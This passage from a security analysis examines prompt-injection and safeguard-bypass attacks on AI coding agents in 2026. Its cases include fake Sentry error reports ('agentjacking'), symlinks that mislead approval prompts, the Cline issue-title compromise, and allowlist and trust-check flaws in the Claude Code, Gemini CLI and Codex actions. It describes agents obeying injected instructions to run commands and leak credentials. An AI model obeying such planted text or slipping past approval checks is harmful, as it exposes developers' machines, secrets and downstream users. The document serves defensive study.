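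The 2026 article repeats these results without new measurements, but it lists flaws in later releases. In Cursor 1.7 and earlier, a project's rule files combined with permissive settings could let an attacker run commands. Before version 2.0, hidden instructions in a web page could lead the assistant to run commands without approval. Before version 2.3, certain commands could bypass Cursor's list of permitted commands even when the list was empty. Injected text could therefore still trigger commands well after the experiments. The version limits suggest that Cursor's developers were closing individual gaps as researchers found them.

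### A repository with nothing malicious in it

All of these attacks leave a harmful instruction where a careful reader or a scanner might find it. In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, demonstrated one that does not. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* reports that their repository contained no malicious instructions or code, only ordinary set-up notes. When a developer asked Claude Code to get the project running, it followed the notes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification*, it then hit a routine error and ran a set-up script from the repository. The script fetched the harmful command from elsewhere and ran it, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

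eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) and other reports call this prompt injection. As with the Nx prompt, the label fits loosely, because the notes did not compete with the developer's request but told the assistant how to carry it out. A person who followed the notes by hand could have fallen for the same trick, and developers have long run strangers' set-up scripts without reading them. With an agent, the developer may not even know that a script has run.

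ThreatCluster's *AI Coding Agents Vulnerable to Stealthy Malware Execution* relays the researchers' advice to treat automated set-up as untrusted code and have a person approve it. It found no reports of attackers using the method.

### Agentjacking through error reports

Text that misleads an assistant can also come from a connected service such as Sentry, a popular tool that collects error reports from running applications. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their pages so that visitors' browsers can submit reports. Anyone who finds the key can send a false report, though the key does not let them read existing ones.

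In June 2026 the company Tenet Security demonstrated an attack it called "agentjacking" on coding agents connected to Sentry through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools. Tenet submitted false error reports to Sentry containing instructions that looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. When a developer asked the agent to deal with unresolved errors, it read the instructions and ran Tenet's code with the developer's privileges.

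*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attack had an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and that Tenet confirmed it against more than 100 real-world targets. Agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys.

A usable key lets a stranger send false reports, but an organisation is only at risk from this attack if its developers let an agent read them. Muncaster does not give the number of attempts behind the 85%. Accounts also differ on what the figure of 100 counts. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) refers to agents in controlled testing, while SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* refers to AI assistants at more than 100 companies.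 Tenet sells security for autonomous agents, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures. Still, the demonstration shows that the attack works on several leading agents.

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry added a content filter, but attackers may be able to get around it by rewording their reports. Sentry can't shut strangers out, because it has to collect reports from visitors' browsers. The mistaken trust comes later, when the connection delivers a visitor's text to the agent as if Sentry had written it.

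### What a developer can see before approving

Human approval could stop many of these attacks, and it works best when the command itself looks wrong. In one AIShellJack run, Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a change to the machine's login settings, labeled it a sensitive operation and prompted the user to review the commands. A developer who had only asked for tidier code would have had good reason to refuse.

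Often the command gives no such clue. An approval prompt typically shows a command or a file name, but not the text that led the model to propose it. When a developer has asked the assistant to fix an error, installing a package looks reasonable whether the idea came from the model or from a false report. In the 0DIN case, a prompt could have shown the name of the set-up script, but a developer who opened the script would not have found the command it was going to fetch.

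A file's name can also mislead the developer. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, describes a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf that involves symbolic links, which are folder entries that redirect to another file. A developer could approve a change to an apparently ordinary project file, and the assistant would instead alter a sensitive file outside the project. In several cases the agent had identified the real target in its internal reasoning, but the approval prompt didn't show it. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes the resulting approvals as "a rubber stamp". Callahan's *Symlink Trick Bypasses Approval Safeguards in 6 Major AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that three vendors patched the flaw and that Anthropic disputed its classification. Harness code can prevent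 this deception by following the link before asking for approval and showing the developer where it leads.

Approval also has to come before the action. A flaw in Claude Code let a poisoned configuration file run code before the tool asked the developer whether to trust the project (Liu et al., 2026).

VS Code shows a similar prompt through its Workspace Trust feature. If the developer declines, the project opens in a restricted mode that blocks automatic tasks and disables Copilot Chat. This protects people who only want to look at a stranger's code, without making them judge individual commands. But anyone who wants Copilot's help with the project has to trust it first, usually before knowing much about it.

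Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that the team member doubted VS Code would ever open every project in restricted mode, because that would confuse users and greatly change how the editor works. But the team planned to change a default for automatic tasks, and the team member opened proposals to reword the trust question and to stop asking it in system and temporary folders.

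Fewer approval prompts may help, because people who see too many may start to approve them without reading. The evidence for this approval fatigue is indirect here. GitHub considers constant prompts tedious, and Liu and colleagues say that developers frequently turn on automatic execution to work faster. This suggests that people avoid prompts, but doesn't show how carefully they read the ones they get. AIShellJack could not measure this either, because it ran with approvals switched off. GitHub also recommends running the assistant in a container or on a separate cloud machine, where a command that the developer wrongly approves has access to less.

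## Cline, 2026: from an issue title to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. In February 2026, somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line program on npm. The thief probably got the token through an issue title, which a workflow in Cline's repository passed to a language model. Researchers had publicly described this kind of weakness before Cline's developers set up the workflow.

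### The PromptPwnd report

In December 2025 the security company Aikido published Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, which describes workflows that copy text from strangers, such as an issue, a pull request description or a commit message, into the prompt of a coding agent with privileged tools. A prompt injection in that text can leak a secret or change the repository. Aikido found the pattern in workflows built on Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub's AI Inference, and at no fewer than five Fortune 500 companies. It did not name the companies and had confirmed a working attack for only some of the workflows, so some of the companies it counted may not have been exploitable by an outsider.

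Daelman's most detailed case is Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. A workflow there asked a Gemini model to sort new issues. Google's developers had passed each issue's title and body as environment variables, which is the right precaution for a shell, but the same text then went into the prompt. The agent could only print text and view, edit and comment on issues. Even that was too much, because the job also held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a repository token with write access. In a private copy with test credentials, Aikido got the agent to publish those credentials in the issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

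Daelman also warned about a setting in Anthropic's Claude Code action, a ready-made component that a workflow can call. By default, only users who can write to the repository can start the action, but a project can open it to everybody, which Daelman calls "extremely dangerous". In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start such a workflow could almost always obtain a privileged repository token. Leaving the attacker's text out of the prompt did not prevent this, because Claude could still read the text with its own tools. OpenAI's Codex action has the same default and a second protection that a project would also have to weaken.

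Aikido sells a scanner for these mistakes, so it stood to gain from the warning. It also released its detection rules for free, so any project could have run them on its own workflows.

### From the triage bot to version 2.3.0

On 21 December 2025 Cline's developers added a workflow that started Claude whenever somebody opened an issue. To save the maintainers work, Claude was to analyse the issue and reply. The workflow used the setting that Daelman had warned about.

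The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the flaw before the end of the month. Khan (2026) recounts in *Clinejection* that he reported it privately to Cline through GitHub on 1 January and also emailed the company's security address. He wrote again on 8 January, sent a direct message to Cline's chief executive on 18 January and emailed the security address again on 7 February. He received only one reply, which looked automatic and gave a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes.

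Cline then began replacing the credentials that the flaw could have exposed. These were publishing tokens for npm and for two registries of editor extensions, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code Marketplace and the independent OpenVSX. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced every publishing credential and revoked the old ones. Cline said it had also checked all releases since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones.

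The answer was wrong about npm. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), staff had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. To check their work, they had looked at npm's list of the organisation's tokens. It showed no active tokens, but it did not include the exposed token's type. Testing the exposed token would have shown that it still worked, and the anonymous message had given them good reason to test it.

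At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. According to Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change from the previous release was a set-up script that also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. Cline's extension for Visual Studio Code and its plugin for the JetBrains editors were not affected.

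The security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. According to Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, the release stood out because it lacked provenance and had been published by a user account, whereas earlier releases had come from the project's pipeline. Even so, it remained available as the latest version for about eight hours. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23, deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, and this time revoked the right token.

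npm had distributed the malicious Nx releases without provenance too. Cline, like Nx after its attack, used npm's Trusted Publisher system. But Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers from the package's metadata that the maintainers had never disabled publishing by token, although npm strongly recommends doing so. Cline's advisory gives the remedy as a move to publishing through GitHub Actions with provenance, which is odd if earlier releases already worked that way, as Likhith reports. Probably the real change was to give up the long-lived token, since a safer route does little good while the old one stays open.

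Cline told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable" and promised to deal with security reports promptly. The delay mattered because the first known attempt to attack the bot came on 28 January, almost four weeks after Khan's first report, and the eventual fix took half an hour.

### Five trust decisions

On its own, the triage job did not look dangerous. Its repository token could read the code and write to issues but not change files, and the only valuable secret was a key for Anthropic's models. Neither was enough to publish a release. The path from an issue title to npm depended on five decisions about what to trust, and for most of them, a different choice would have stopped the attack.

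The first was to let any GitHub user start the bot. If Cline had kept the action's default, a stranger's issue would not have started a run. But that would also have removed most of the bot's benefit, which was to triage strangers' issues before a maintainer got to them. Cline could have compromised by having a maintainer start each run by hand. The maintainer would then have seen the title, which contained the attack, before the bot ran.

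The workflow then copied the title directly into Claude's prompt. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) advises never doing this with text that users control. Leaving out the title would have stopped an attack that relied on the workflow to insert it, but a bot has to read an issue to sort it, and Aikido found that text Claude fetched for itself could do the same damage. The only change certain to block this step was to keep strangers' text away from the model altogether, which for a triage bot means switching it off, as Cline did on 9 February.

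Cline had also given Claude tools to run shell commands, change files and browse the web, none of which a bot needs to label a bug report. Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository with Claude Opus 4.5, the model named in Cline's workflow. Claude carried out the injected instruction every time, though Khan does not give the number of attempts. The instruction was to install a package whose set-up script ran during installation, so Claude had no opportunity to inspect the code first.

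Khan advised removing the shell and the editing tools, leaving Claude able to read files and make the few GitHub calls that triage requires. This would have stopped the stranger's text from causing a program to run, but it would not have removed every risk. The agent in Google's repository could run only a short list of commands, and Aikido still extracted the job's credentials. But Cline's publishing tokens were not in the triage job, so a leak of that kind could not have exposed them.

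The fourth decision, which concerned a build cache, made it possible for the attack to reach those tokens. GitHub lets workflows cache downloaded libraries and other files so that later jobs need not fetch them again. All workflows that run on a repository's main branch share one cache and can write to it, even those not set up to use caching. Cline's triage bot ran on the main branch, as did the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. The nightly workflow loaded its libraries from the cache and held the publishing tokens. Anyone who could run code in the triage job could therefore affect what ran in the release job, although this was not apparent from the triage job's token.

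A project can break this link by having its release jobs fetch everything afresh. Khan argues that for a release, integrity matters more than a few minutes of build time, and it is hard to see a case on the other side. Cline's workflow for full releases already ran without the cache, and on 9 February the company removed caching from its other publishing workflows. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (November 2026), Worty and Madder reported a similar chain from the issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository, through the cache, towards the Codex package on npm.

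Finally, the credentials for publishing nightly test versions could also publish full releases. Cline may have kept separate tokens for the two, but that would not have prevented this. The two extension registries tie a token to a publisher, and Cline released both versions of its extension under the same publisher. On npm, a token can be limited to a single package, but Cline used one package for both. Khan recommended a separate package and publisher for the nightly versions. Someone who stole a nightly token could then have reached only the people who had chosen to install those versions.

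In its first reply to Khan, Cline said that requiring a maintainer to approve each full release had reduced its exposure. The approval step protected the release workflow, but the registries accept an upload from anyone with a valid token, so a thief could bypass the workflow. Nx's protection of its main branch had failed for a similar reason.

Changes to the tools, the cache and the publishing rights are safeguards outside the model, of the kind the NCSC favours. The cache and publishing changes would also have helped against an attacker who got into the pipeline without using a model. Snyk compares Cline's case with a December 2024 attack on the Python package Ultralytics, in which the attackers exploited a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow and published malicious versions. Khan likewise says that every technique in the Cline chain was already well documented. The new part was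 the entry point, since the attacker could start with a sentence of English in an issue, without proposing code to the project or taking over a maintainer's account. The attack also did not need a fault in Anthropic's action, although researchers have found some.

### Whether the thief came in through the bot

Cline's post-mortem confirms that the flaw existed and that somebody published version 2.3.0 with a token the flaw had exposed, but it describes the steps in between as things an attacker could do. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief took the token. Most reports nevertheless present the whole chain as established. The Hacker News (2026), for example, describes the attack that Khan had warned of and then states that this is "exactly what happened".

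The evidence that the attacker got in through the bot is circumstantial but fairly strong. Much of it comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an investigation that the security researcher Michael Bargury carried out with an AI security tool. Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered an issue that its author had tried to hide. An account whose name imitated GitHub's automation had opened issue 8904 in Cline's repository on 28 January, with a prompt injection in the title. About five minutes later the issue was closed under a new title that made it look like a user's mistake. The same account opened and closed more test issues over the next three days.

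Khan had separately noticed in Cline's build records that several nightly release runs failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. Khan recognised the failures as the mark of a tool that Khan had written and published to demonstrate cache attacks. In the anonymous message of 10 February, the sender claimed to hold working credentials, and the unauthorised release a week later showed that somebody did. This sequence would be expected if the account behind issue 8904 had succeeded.

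Two steps in this account are inferred. No published record shows Claude following the instructions in issue 8904 or the npm token leaving Cline's pipeline, and the attacker deleted the files that the injected instruction pointed to. The person who opened the issue also may not have been the one who published version 2.3.0 almost three weeks later, since stolen tokens can be passed on. Bargury attributes both the issue and the release to the same account with high confidence. That confidence seems justified for the issue, but for the release it rests mainly on the lack of another suspect. Khan, writing before the release, called the triage bot "the most obvious path" without claiming to know.

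#### Whether the attacker copied Khan's tests

Issue 8904 appeared 12 days before Khan published anything, so Khan's article cannot have been the attacker's source. Bargury proposes that the attacker found Khan's experiments. Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of Cline's repository, and from 2 January anybody could read the test issues there. Khan confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public "until recently".

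The attacker is much more likely to have copied Khan's tests than to have found the flaw independently, although only the attacker could confirm this. The title of issue 8904 closely followed the wording of the tests and used the same invented package name. Independent discovery was still possible, because Aikido had described the pattern in December and Cline's workflow was public.

Some readers thought Khan's decision to publish had led to the attack, or suspected Khan of testing on Cline itself. Khan later added a note, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, clarifying that the tests ran only on the copy. If Bargury is right, the harm came from those tests, which had already disclosed the flaw less deliberately because they were public. Aikido had avoided this risk with Google by testing in a private copy. Still, Cline had known of the flaw since 1 January, and fixing it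 quickly would have made the public tests useless to anyone who found them.

#### Why the thief installed OpenClaw

With control of a set-up script, the thief could have installed almost anything, including software that steals passwords. Because the thief chose a legitimate program, most commentators doubt that the aim was to do damage. Plate thinks the attack was more like a prank. Bargury found that the account behind issue 8904 had also probed a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic. He says the repository was set up for people who hunt security flaws for rewards, and concludes that the attacker was one of them and was giving a demonstration. Readers who discussed the case under LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) mostly suspected a joke, though one suggested that the attacker was trying to inflate OpenClaw's installation figures.

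The motive remains unknown. A demonstration would fit the harmless payload and perhaps the anonymous warning, if the same person sent it. But bug bounty hunters do not ordinarily test the flaws they find on a company's customers, and they are not supposed to.

### Why 4,000 downloads are not 4,000 harmed machines

Likhith reports that version 2.3.0 was downloaded about 4,000 times. When the story reached LWN through a post from the company grith.ai, the figure was given as 4,000 installations in the text and 4,000 compromised developer machines in the headline.

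npm counts files that it has sent out. In npm's *numeric precision matters*, an older explanation of its statistics, the registry says that the count includes automated build servers, mirrors that keep copies of every package, and robots that download packages to analyse them. The number is therefore "much larger" than the number of people who typed an install command. A mirror or a robot that only stores or scans the package never runs its set-up script. A build server does run it, but often on a temporary machine that disappears when the job ends, and a project that starts a fresh machine for every build can add to the count many times in a day.

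The figure also looks like normal traffic. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of Cline's package for the 30 days up to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. So the unauthorised version was downloaded about as often as any version of Cline would have been in that time, by the usual mixture of people and machines. Nobody has published a count of the computers that ended up with OpenClaw. Some certainly did, because Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, as quoted by The Hacker News.

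Assessments of the harm OpenClaw did on those computers differ. Likhith treats it as a dangerous implant because it has broad access to the user's files and terminal and can run permanently in the background. Plate points out that version 2.3.0 neither installed nor started the background service. The program would have stayed inactive on the disk until somebody set it up, which makes Plate's low estimate of the damage more convincing. Plate saw no need for affected users to replace their passwords and keys, but Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, recommended it as a precaution. Cline reported no evidence that anyone's data had been exposed.

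Cline rated the incident low severity in its advisory, but Bargury objects that it is "as high as it gets". The low rating is reasonable for what version 2.3.0 did to the people who installed it. Bargury is instead judging the access the thief had obtained, which was enough to send any program to Cline's users.

That access may have extended beyond npm, because the nightly workflow also held the tokens for the two extension registries. Cline's extension had passed five million installs, many of them on editors that update extensions automatically. If the thief took all three tokens at the end of January, as the failed runs suggest is possible, they could have published a malicious extension at any time until Cline replaced the extension registry tokens after 9 February. Cline's audit found that nobody had published one.

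## The vendors' own GitHub actions: checks that misjudged the user, the command or the file

Cline had turned off the check that decides who may start Anthropic's Claude Code action. In early January 2026, leaving the check on did not fully protect a project either, because the check let in strangers who used one kind of account. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish an official action that runs their coding agent in a workflow, and during 2026 researchers found ways past the safeguards around all three agents. In most of these cases, one piece of software approved a user, a command or a file, and another treated that approval as covering more than the first had checked.

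Such mistakes matter more in a workflow than in an editor. On a developer's machine, the harness can prompt the developer about anything doubtful. A workflow runs unattended, so the vendor has to decide in advance what the agent may do, and every project that installs the action inherits those decisions.

### Any GitHub App counted as trusted

By default, only users with write access to the repository can use the Claude Code action. This keeps strangers' text away from an agent that, in a standard installation, can change code, issues, pull requests and even workflow files.

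In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, describes a flaw in this rule. The action checked the permissions of ordinary accounts but let through every GitHub App (an identity that a program uses to act on GitHub), whatever the app's permissions.

The exception was unsafe because an app can act on a public repository whose administrators never installed it. Administrators choose which apps to install and what those apps may do, but anyone can register an app, install it on their own repository, and then use it to open issues and pull requests on any public repository, as any user can. The action checked only that an app had triggered the event, then proceeded as if an administrator had approved that app.

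The flaw affected only agent mode, one of the action's two modes, which runs a prompt that the workflow's author wrote in advance. In tag mode, where Claude responds when somebody mentions it in an issue or comment, the action also checked that the account belonged to a person. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic added the check to agent mode on 16 January. The action now refuses all apps by default. This is less precise than working out which apps an administrator has approved, and it inconveniences projects whose own bots start Claude, but the action no longer relies on an assumption about how apps get their access.

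In RyotaK's test repositories, an issue could lead Claude to reveal the job's credentials, including the one the job uses to prove its identity to outside services. Anthropic's server exchanges that credential for a token with the broad write access described above. A maintainer could therefore have been exposed even after giving the job's own repository token very few permissions.

Anthropic used a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and used it to attack the projects that depend on it. RyotaK says all of those projects would have been compromised, but a project that pins the action to an exact commit would not have picked up the change. The Hacker News reports no public sign that anyone used this route against a real target.

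### The example workflow that other projects copied

On 17 January RyotaK reported another problem, which attackers could exploit without an app. Anthropic's official example of an issue triage workflow, which many repositories had copied, used the setting that lets anybody start the action. Cline's unauthorised release on 17 February probably began with a workflow of this kind.

Anthropic's documentation did call the setting a significant security risk, reserving it for workflows with "extremely limited permissions" and giving issue labelling as a suitable use. RyotaK objects that even a labelling job is not safe. Permission to write to issues also allows editing or deleting other people's issues. The job has to hold a key for Anthropic's models, which is worth stealing, and one of the action's defaults let data out of the job. The documentation therefore understated the risk, and a maintainer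 who started from the vendor's own example had little reason to suspect that labelling was unsafe.

Issues could also be edited after the action had checked the user's permissions. When a maintainer opened an issue asking Claude for help, the action confirmed that the maintainer had write access, and Claude fetched the text a little later. Somebody who had stolen the triage job's token could change the text in between, and Claude would read it as the maintainer's request. Anthropic fixed this by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the event that started the run. CodeAnt AI later found that the action could take this cutoff time from a different user's event and so accept text written too late.

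Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) 4.0, the usual severity scale for security flaws, and paid $4,800 in rewards. It fixed the flaws in several rounds between February and April because RyotaK kept finding ways around the fixes. Anthropic changed the default that had let data out and now removes credentials from the environment of any program Claude starts. Version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes.

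RyotaK still advises against opening the action to everybody, even in a job with no obvious way to send data out. By June RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. For workflows that read strangers' text, The Hacker News advises withholding every secret except the model key and the repository token, and removing tools that could send data out. A project that wants automatic triage can follow this milder advice, but a stranger might then obtain the key and spend the project's money.

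### Why a checker and a program can read one command differently

A command checker has to predict what a line of text will do when it runs. If the checker approves the line, a shell splits it into a program name and arguments, and the program then interprets the arguments by its own rules. The prediction is right only if the checker interprets the line the same way the shell and the program do.

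A checker that approves every line beginning with a permitted command will also approve a forbidden command later on the same line. To avoid this, it has to split the line exactly as the shell would, but shell grammar is hard to copy, and different operating systems use different shells.

A checker that parses the shell's grammar correctly can still misjudge what the program will do. The shell treats an argument as plain data, which is why passing the title as an argument fixed the bug-report log. But some programs treat certain arguments as instructions, and an argument may even name another program to start. Such a line contains no suspicious shell punctuation, so a search for it finds nothing.

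Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, found a mismatch of this kind in Anthropic's action. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports on Meged's August talk at Black Hat USA, a large security conference. Meged tested all three vendors' agents in their default configurations against the vendors' own repositories, so the vendors could not blame a careless user.

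The Claude Code action ran 23 injection checks on commands. It also had to approve some commands in advance, because Claude needs to save its changes and nobody is present to confirm each step. One approved program accepted an argument giving the location of another program to run, but the checks treated that argument as harmless text. An attacker could therefore use an instruction injected into an issue to run a command of their choice on the machine that held the workflow's secrets.

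Anthropic responded by removing general shell access from the action's defaults. This was a better fix than adding a twenty-fourth check for that one argument, because the same program or another on the list might accept other arguments with a similar effect.

#### Lists of safe commands that drift apart

The repair did not change another list, built into Claude Code itself, of more than 40 read-only commands that Claude could run without asking. A shorter list determined which of these commands had to stay inside the project's folder. Meged found commands that were on the first list but missing from the second, and Claude could use them to read files anywhere on the runner. Microsoft (2026) separately found that the action could expose workflow secrets when Claude processed untrusted content from GitHub.

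The long list recorded commands that change nothing, and the short one recorded commands whose file paths needed checking. A developer who adds a command to one list has to remember the other. If they forget, nothing breaks, and no test fails unless somebody has written one for that case. A single list that confined every command to the project folder by default would be safer, because a forgotten exception would block a legitimate command and users would complain.

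Anthropic patched the action again, and Meged turned to a third list, the well-known sites that Claude Code's web-fetching tool could visit without asking for permission. The list let Claude read documentation without interruptions. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Claude Code had approved one site as a whole, including parts where outsiders can publish their own material, and the approval overrode any list of permitted tools that the user had set. An attacker could use this to get data out through injected text. The site's reputation was relevant to whether its documentation was safe to read, but it did not show that every request to the site was harmless.

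The flaw was present in Claude Code from version 0.2.54, and MITRE (2026) lists 2.1.163 as the fixed version. According to Anthropic's advisory, which GitLab reproduces, installations with automatic updates had already received the fix.

INCIBE lists this flaw as medium severity, whereas Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, calls Meged's findings critical. INCIBE's record covers only the web approval, which an attacker could exploit only after getting Claude to read their text, while Underhill describes the complete attacks, including the one that ran commands. Medium is a fair rating for a developer who rarely shows Claude anything from strangers, but it understates the danger to a public repository where Claude reads every new issue.

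#### The same fault across products

Mistakes in command checkers are common well beyond Anthropic's products. In *Bad Vibes*, a talk at Black Hat Asia, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman counted 26 command-injection reports they had made across 16 coding tools. Claude Code and AWS's Kiro accounted for four each, Cursor for three, and Gemini CLI and Roo Code for two each. The other 11 products, including Codex and Copilot in VS Code, had one each. Only seven of the 26 had led to a public or reserved vulnerability number.

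The counts cannot be used to rank the products by safety, because they depend on how long the researchers spent on each tool and how many commands it runs without asking. A product with only one report may have a thorough checker, or the researchers may have searched it only briefly. The counts do show that separate teams kept making the same kind of error, as one would expect if judging commands as text is the main difficulty.

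### Google's list that had no effect

Gemini CLI has a mode that approves every tool request automatically, which suits a workflow because nobody is there to answer. Google recommended that projects using this mode to sort strangers' issues also set a strict allowlist, a list of the only commands the agent may run. According to Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), earlier versions ignored the detailed entries on that list when automatic approval was on, so if a project permitted one harmless shell command, Gemini could run any shell command.

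A maintainer who had followed Google's advice would have seen a short, sensible list in the settings and concluded that the agent could do little harm. Daelman's December 2025 account of Google's own issue-sorting workflow described such a list. If that workflow ran with automatic approval, as Meged reports for the version tested later, the list did not really limit what the agent could do.

As a further safeguard, Google removed credentials from the environment it gave the agent. Witts reports that this failed because the process that started the agent still held the credentials, and the agent could read that process. Removing them would have worked only if the operating system had also isolated the two processes from each other.

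From version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI applies the allowlist even when automatic approval is on. Google warned that some existing workflows might now fail silently because they relied on commands missing from their allowlists. This side effect shows how far an agent's actual behaviour can differ from its written permissions when nobody tests what the list refuses.

### Accepting an issue number instead of a command

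One of Anthropic's fixes after RyotaK's reports avoided having to judge commands. Triage workflows commonly let Claude run a GitHub command that displays an issue. The command also accepts other kinds of argument in place of an issue number, which injected text could use to send data to an outsider.

Anthropic put a small program, called a wrapper, between Claude and the GitHub command. When Claude uses it to view an issue, the wrapper accepts only a single argument made up entirely of digits. Programmers would call this a typed argument, because the wrapper requires a particular kind of value instead of evaluating arbitrary text.

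The action's 23 checks describe what a dangerous command may look like, so their developers have to foresee every form that danger can take, while the wrapper's developer only has to describe a valid request. If GitHub adds a feature to the underlying program, digits in that position will most likely still mean an issue number, but a checker that reads whole commands might need a new rule. The wrapper works the same way as the prepared command for attaching a label to a bug report.

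The wrapper works only if Claude has no other way to reach the GitHub program, because an injected instruction could otherwise bypass it. Even then, a hijacked model can supply a valid value for a bad reason, such as to view an issue unrelated to its task. On a public repository this does little damage, since anybody can read the issues.

Some values, such as the text of a comment, cannot be tightly restricted. A wrapper can set which issue the comment goes to but cannot easily tell whether the text includes a secret. An agent that repairs bugs also has to build the project and run its tests, which executes whatever code the project contains. Typed arguments suit jobs with a few predictable operations, such as triage. In more open-ended work they can protect individual steps, but the job also needs limits on what a running program can access.

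### Configuration files that arrive with a pull request

The attacks described so far required the model to follow instructions in the stranger's text. In some cases the stranger could attack without going through the model, because the harness itself read a file the stranger had written.

The advisory that corrected Google's allowlist also covered a flaw in how Gemini CLI decided whether to trust a folder. When a developer starts Gemini CLI by hand, it asks whether to trust the current folder before loading settings from it. Older versions running unattended could not ask and treated the folder as trusted. In a workflow that reviews pull requests, the folder may contain a stranger's proposed files, including settings for Gemini CLI. Novee, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), explains that such settings could run commands on the host before the agent's sandbox started. The attack therefore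 did not depend on the model following an injected instruction.

Google reversed the assumption, so an unattended run now ignores the folder's settings until the workflow's author declares the folder trusted. Witts describes this as a redesign of the agent's entire trust model, but the advisory lists only a new default for folders and the enforcement of allowlists. The new default alone was enough to break existing workflows, and Google accepted that.

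Under the new default, the maintainer must decide whether to declare the folder trusted. Google tells projects that handle only trusted contributions to do so. It tells projects that handle strangers' contributions to follow its guidance on hardening the workflow first. Gemini CLI cannot tell whether they have done this, and a maintainer whose workflow has just stopped working may be tempted to restore the old behaviour with one line and leave the hardening for later. Still, a person now has to choose to trust the folder, and a reviewer can see that choice in the workflow file.

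Google said the flaw affected only unattended runs, but its GitHub action always runs unattended. The advisory appeared on 24 April and gave the flaw the maximum score of 10. The official record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), followed two months later as CVE-2026-12537. It repeats the score but describes only the settings file, so maintainers had to read the linked advisory to learn about the allowlist. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in the record that it knew of no exploitation.

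Severity scores are a poor way to compare these cases. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists the Gemini flaw as 10 under CVSS version 4 and 7.8 under version 3, while OSV gives it 10 under version 3.1. RyotaK's findings scored 7.8 under version 4. Both vendors' flaws could have let an outsider take over a repository and attack the projects that depend on it, so the difference between 7.8 and 10 is weak evidence that Google's flaw was much worse.

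Anthropic's action had a similar fault. When a maintainer asked Claude about a pull request, the action fetched the proposed branch and loaded configuration files from it. The security company Tenable (2026), which reported the problem on 12 February, found that such a file could name a program, which then started without approval and had access to all the workflow's secrets. The check on the user worked correctly, because a trusted maintainer had started the run, but a stranger had written the files that controlled it.

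Anthropic's fix takes those files from the branch the pull request would merge into, where only the project's maintainers can change them. According to OSV (2026), the action restores them before Claude Code starts. Claude can still read the stranger's version as part of the change under review, but the harness no longer applies it as configuration. This works well for pull requests because a project rarely needs a proposed configuration to take effect before someone approves it.

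At least one attacker, an automated one known as HackerBot-Claw, has tried using a configuration file in practice. In late February 2026 it placed instructions in such a file to steer a Claude-based reviewer, but The Hacker News reports that Claude detected them and refused. That attack depended on the model following the instructions, unlike the program in Tenable's demonstration.

### The Codex workflow with two stages

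OpenAI's workflow for sorting duplicate issues in its own repository was more careful about strangers' text. It ran Codex twice. The first stage read and classified the issue but had no credential to change anything on GitHub. Ordinary code then checked the classification, and a second stage used a GitHub token to apply the result. A stranger's issue that misled the first stage should have caused, at worst, a wrong classification.

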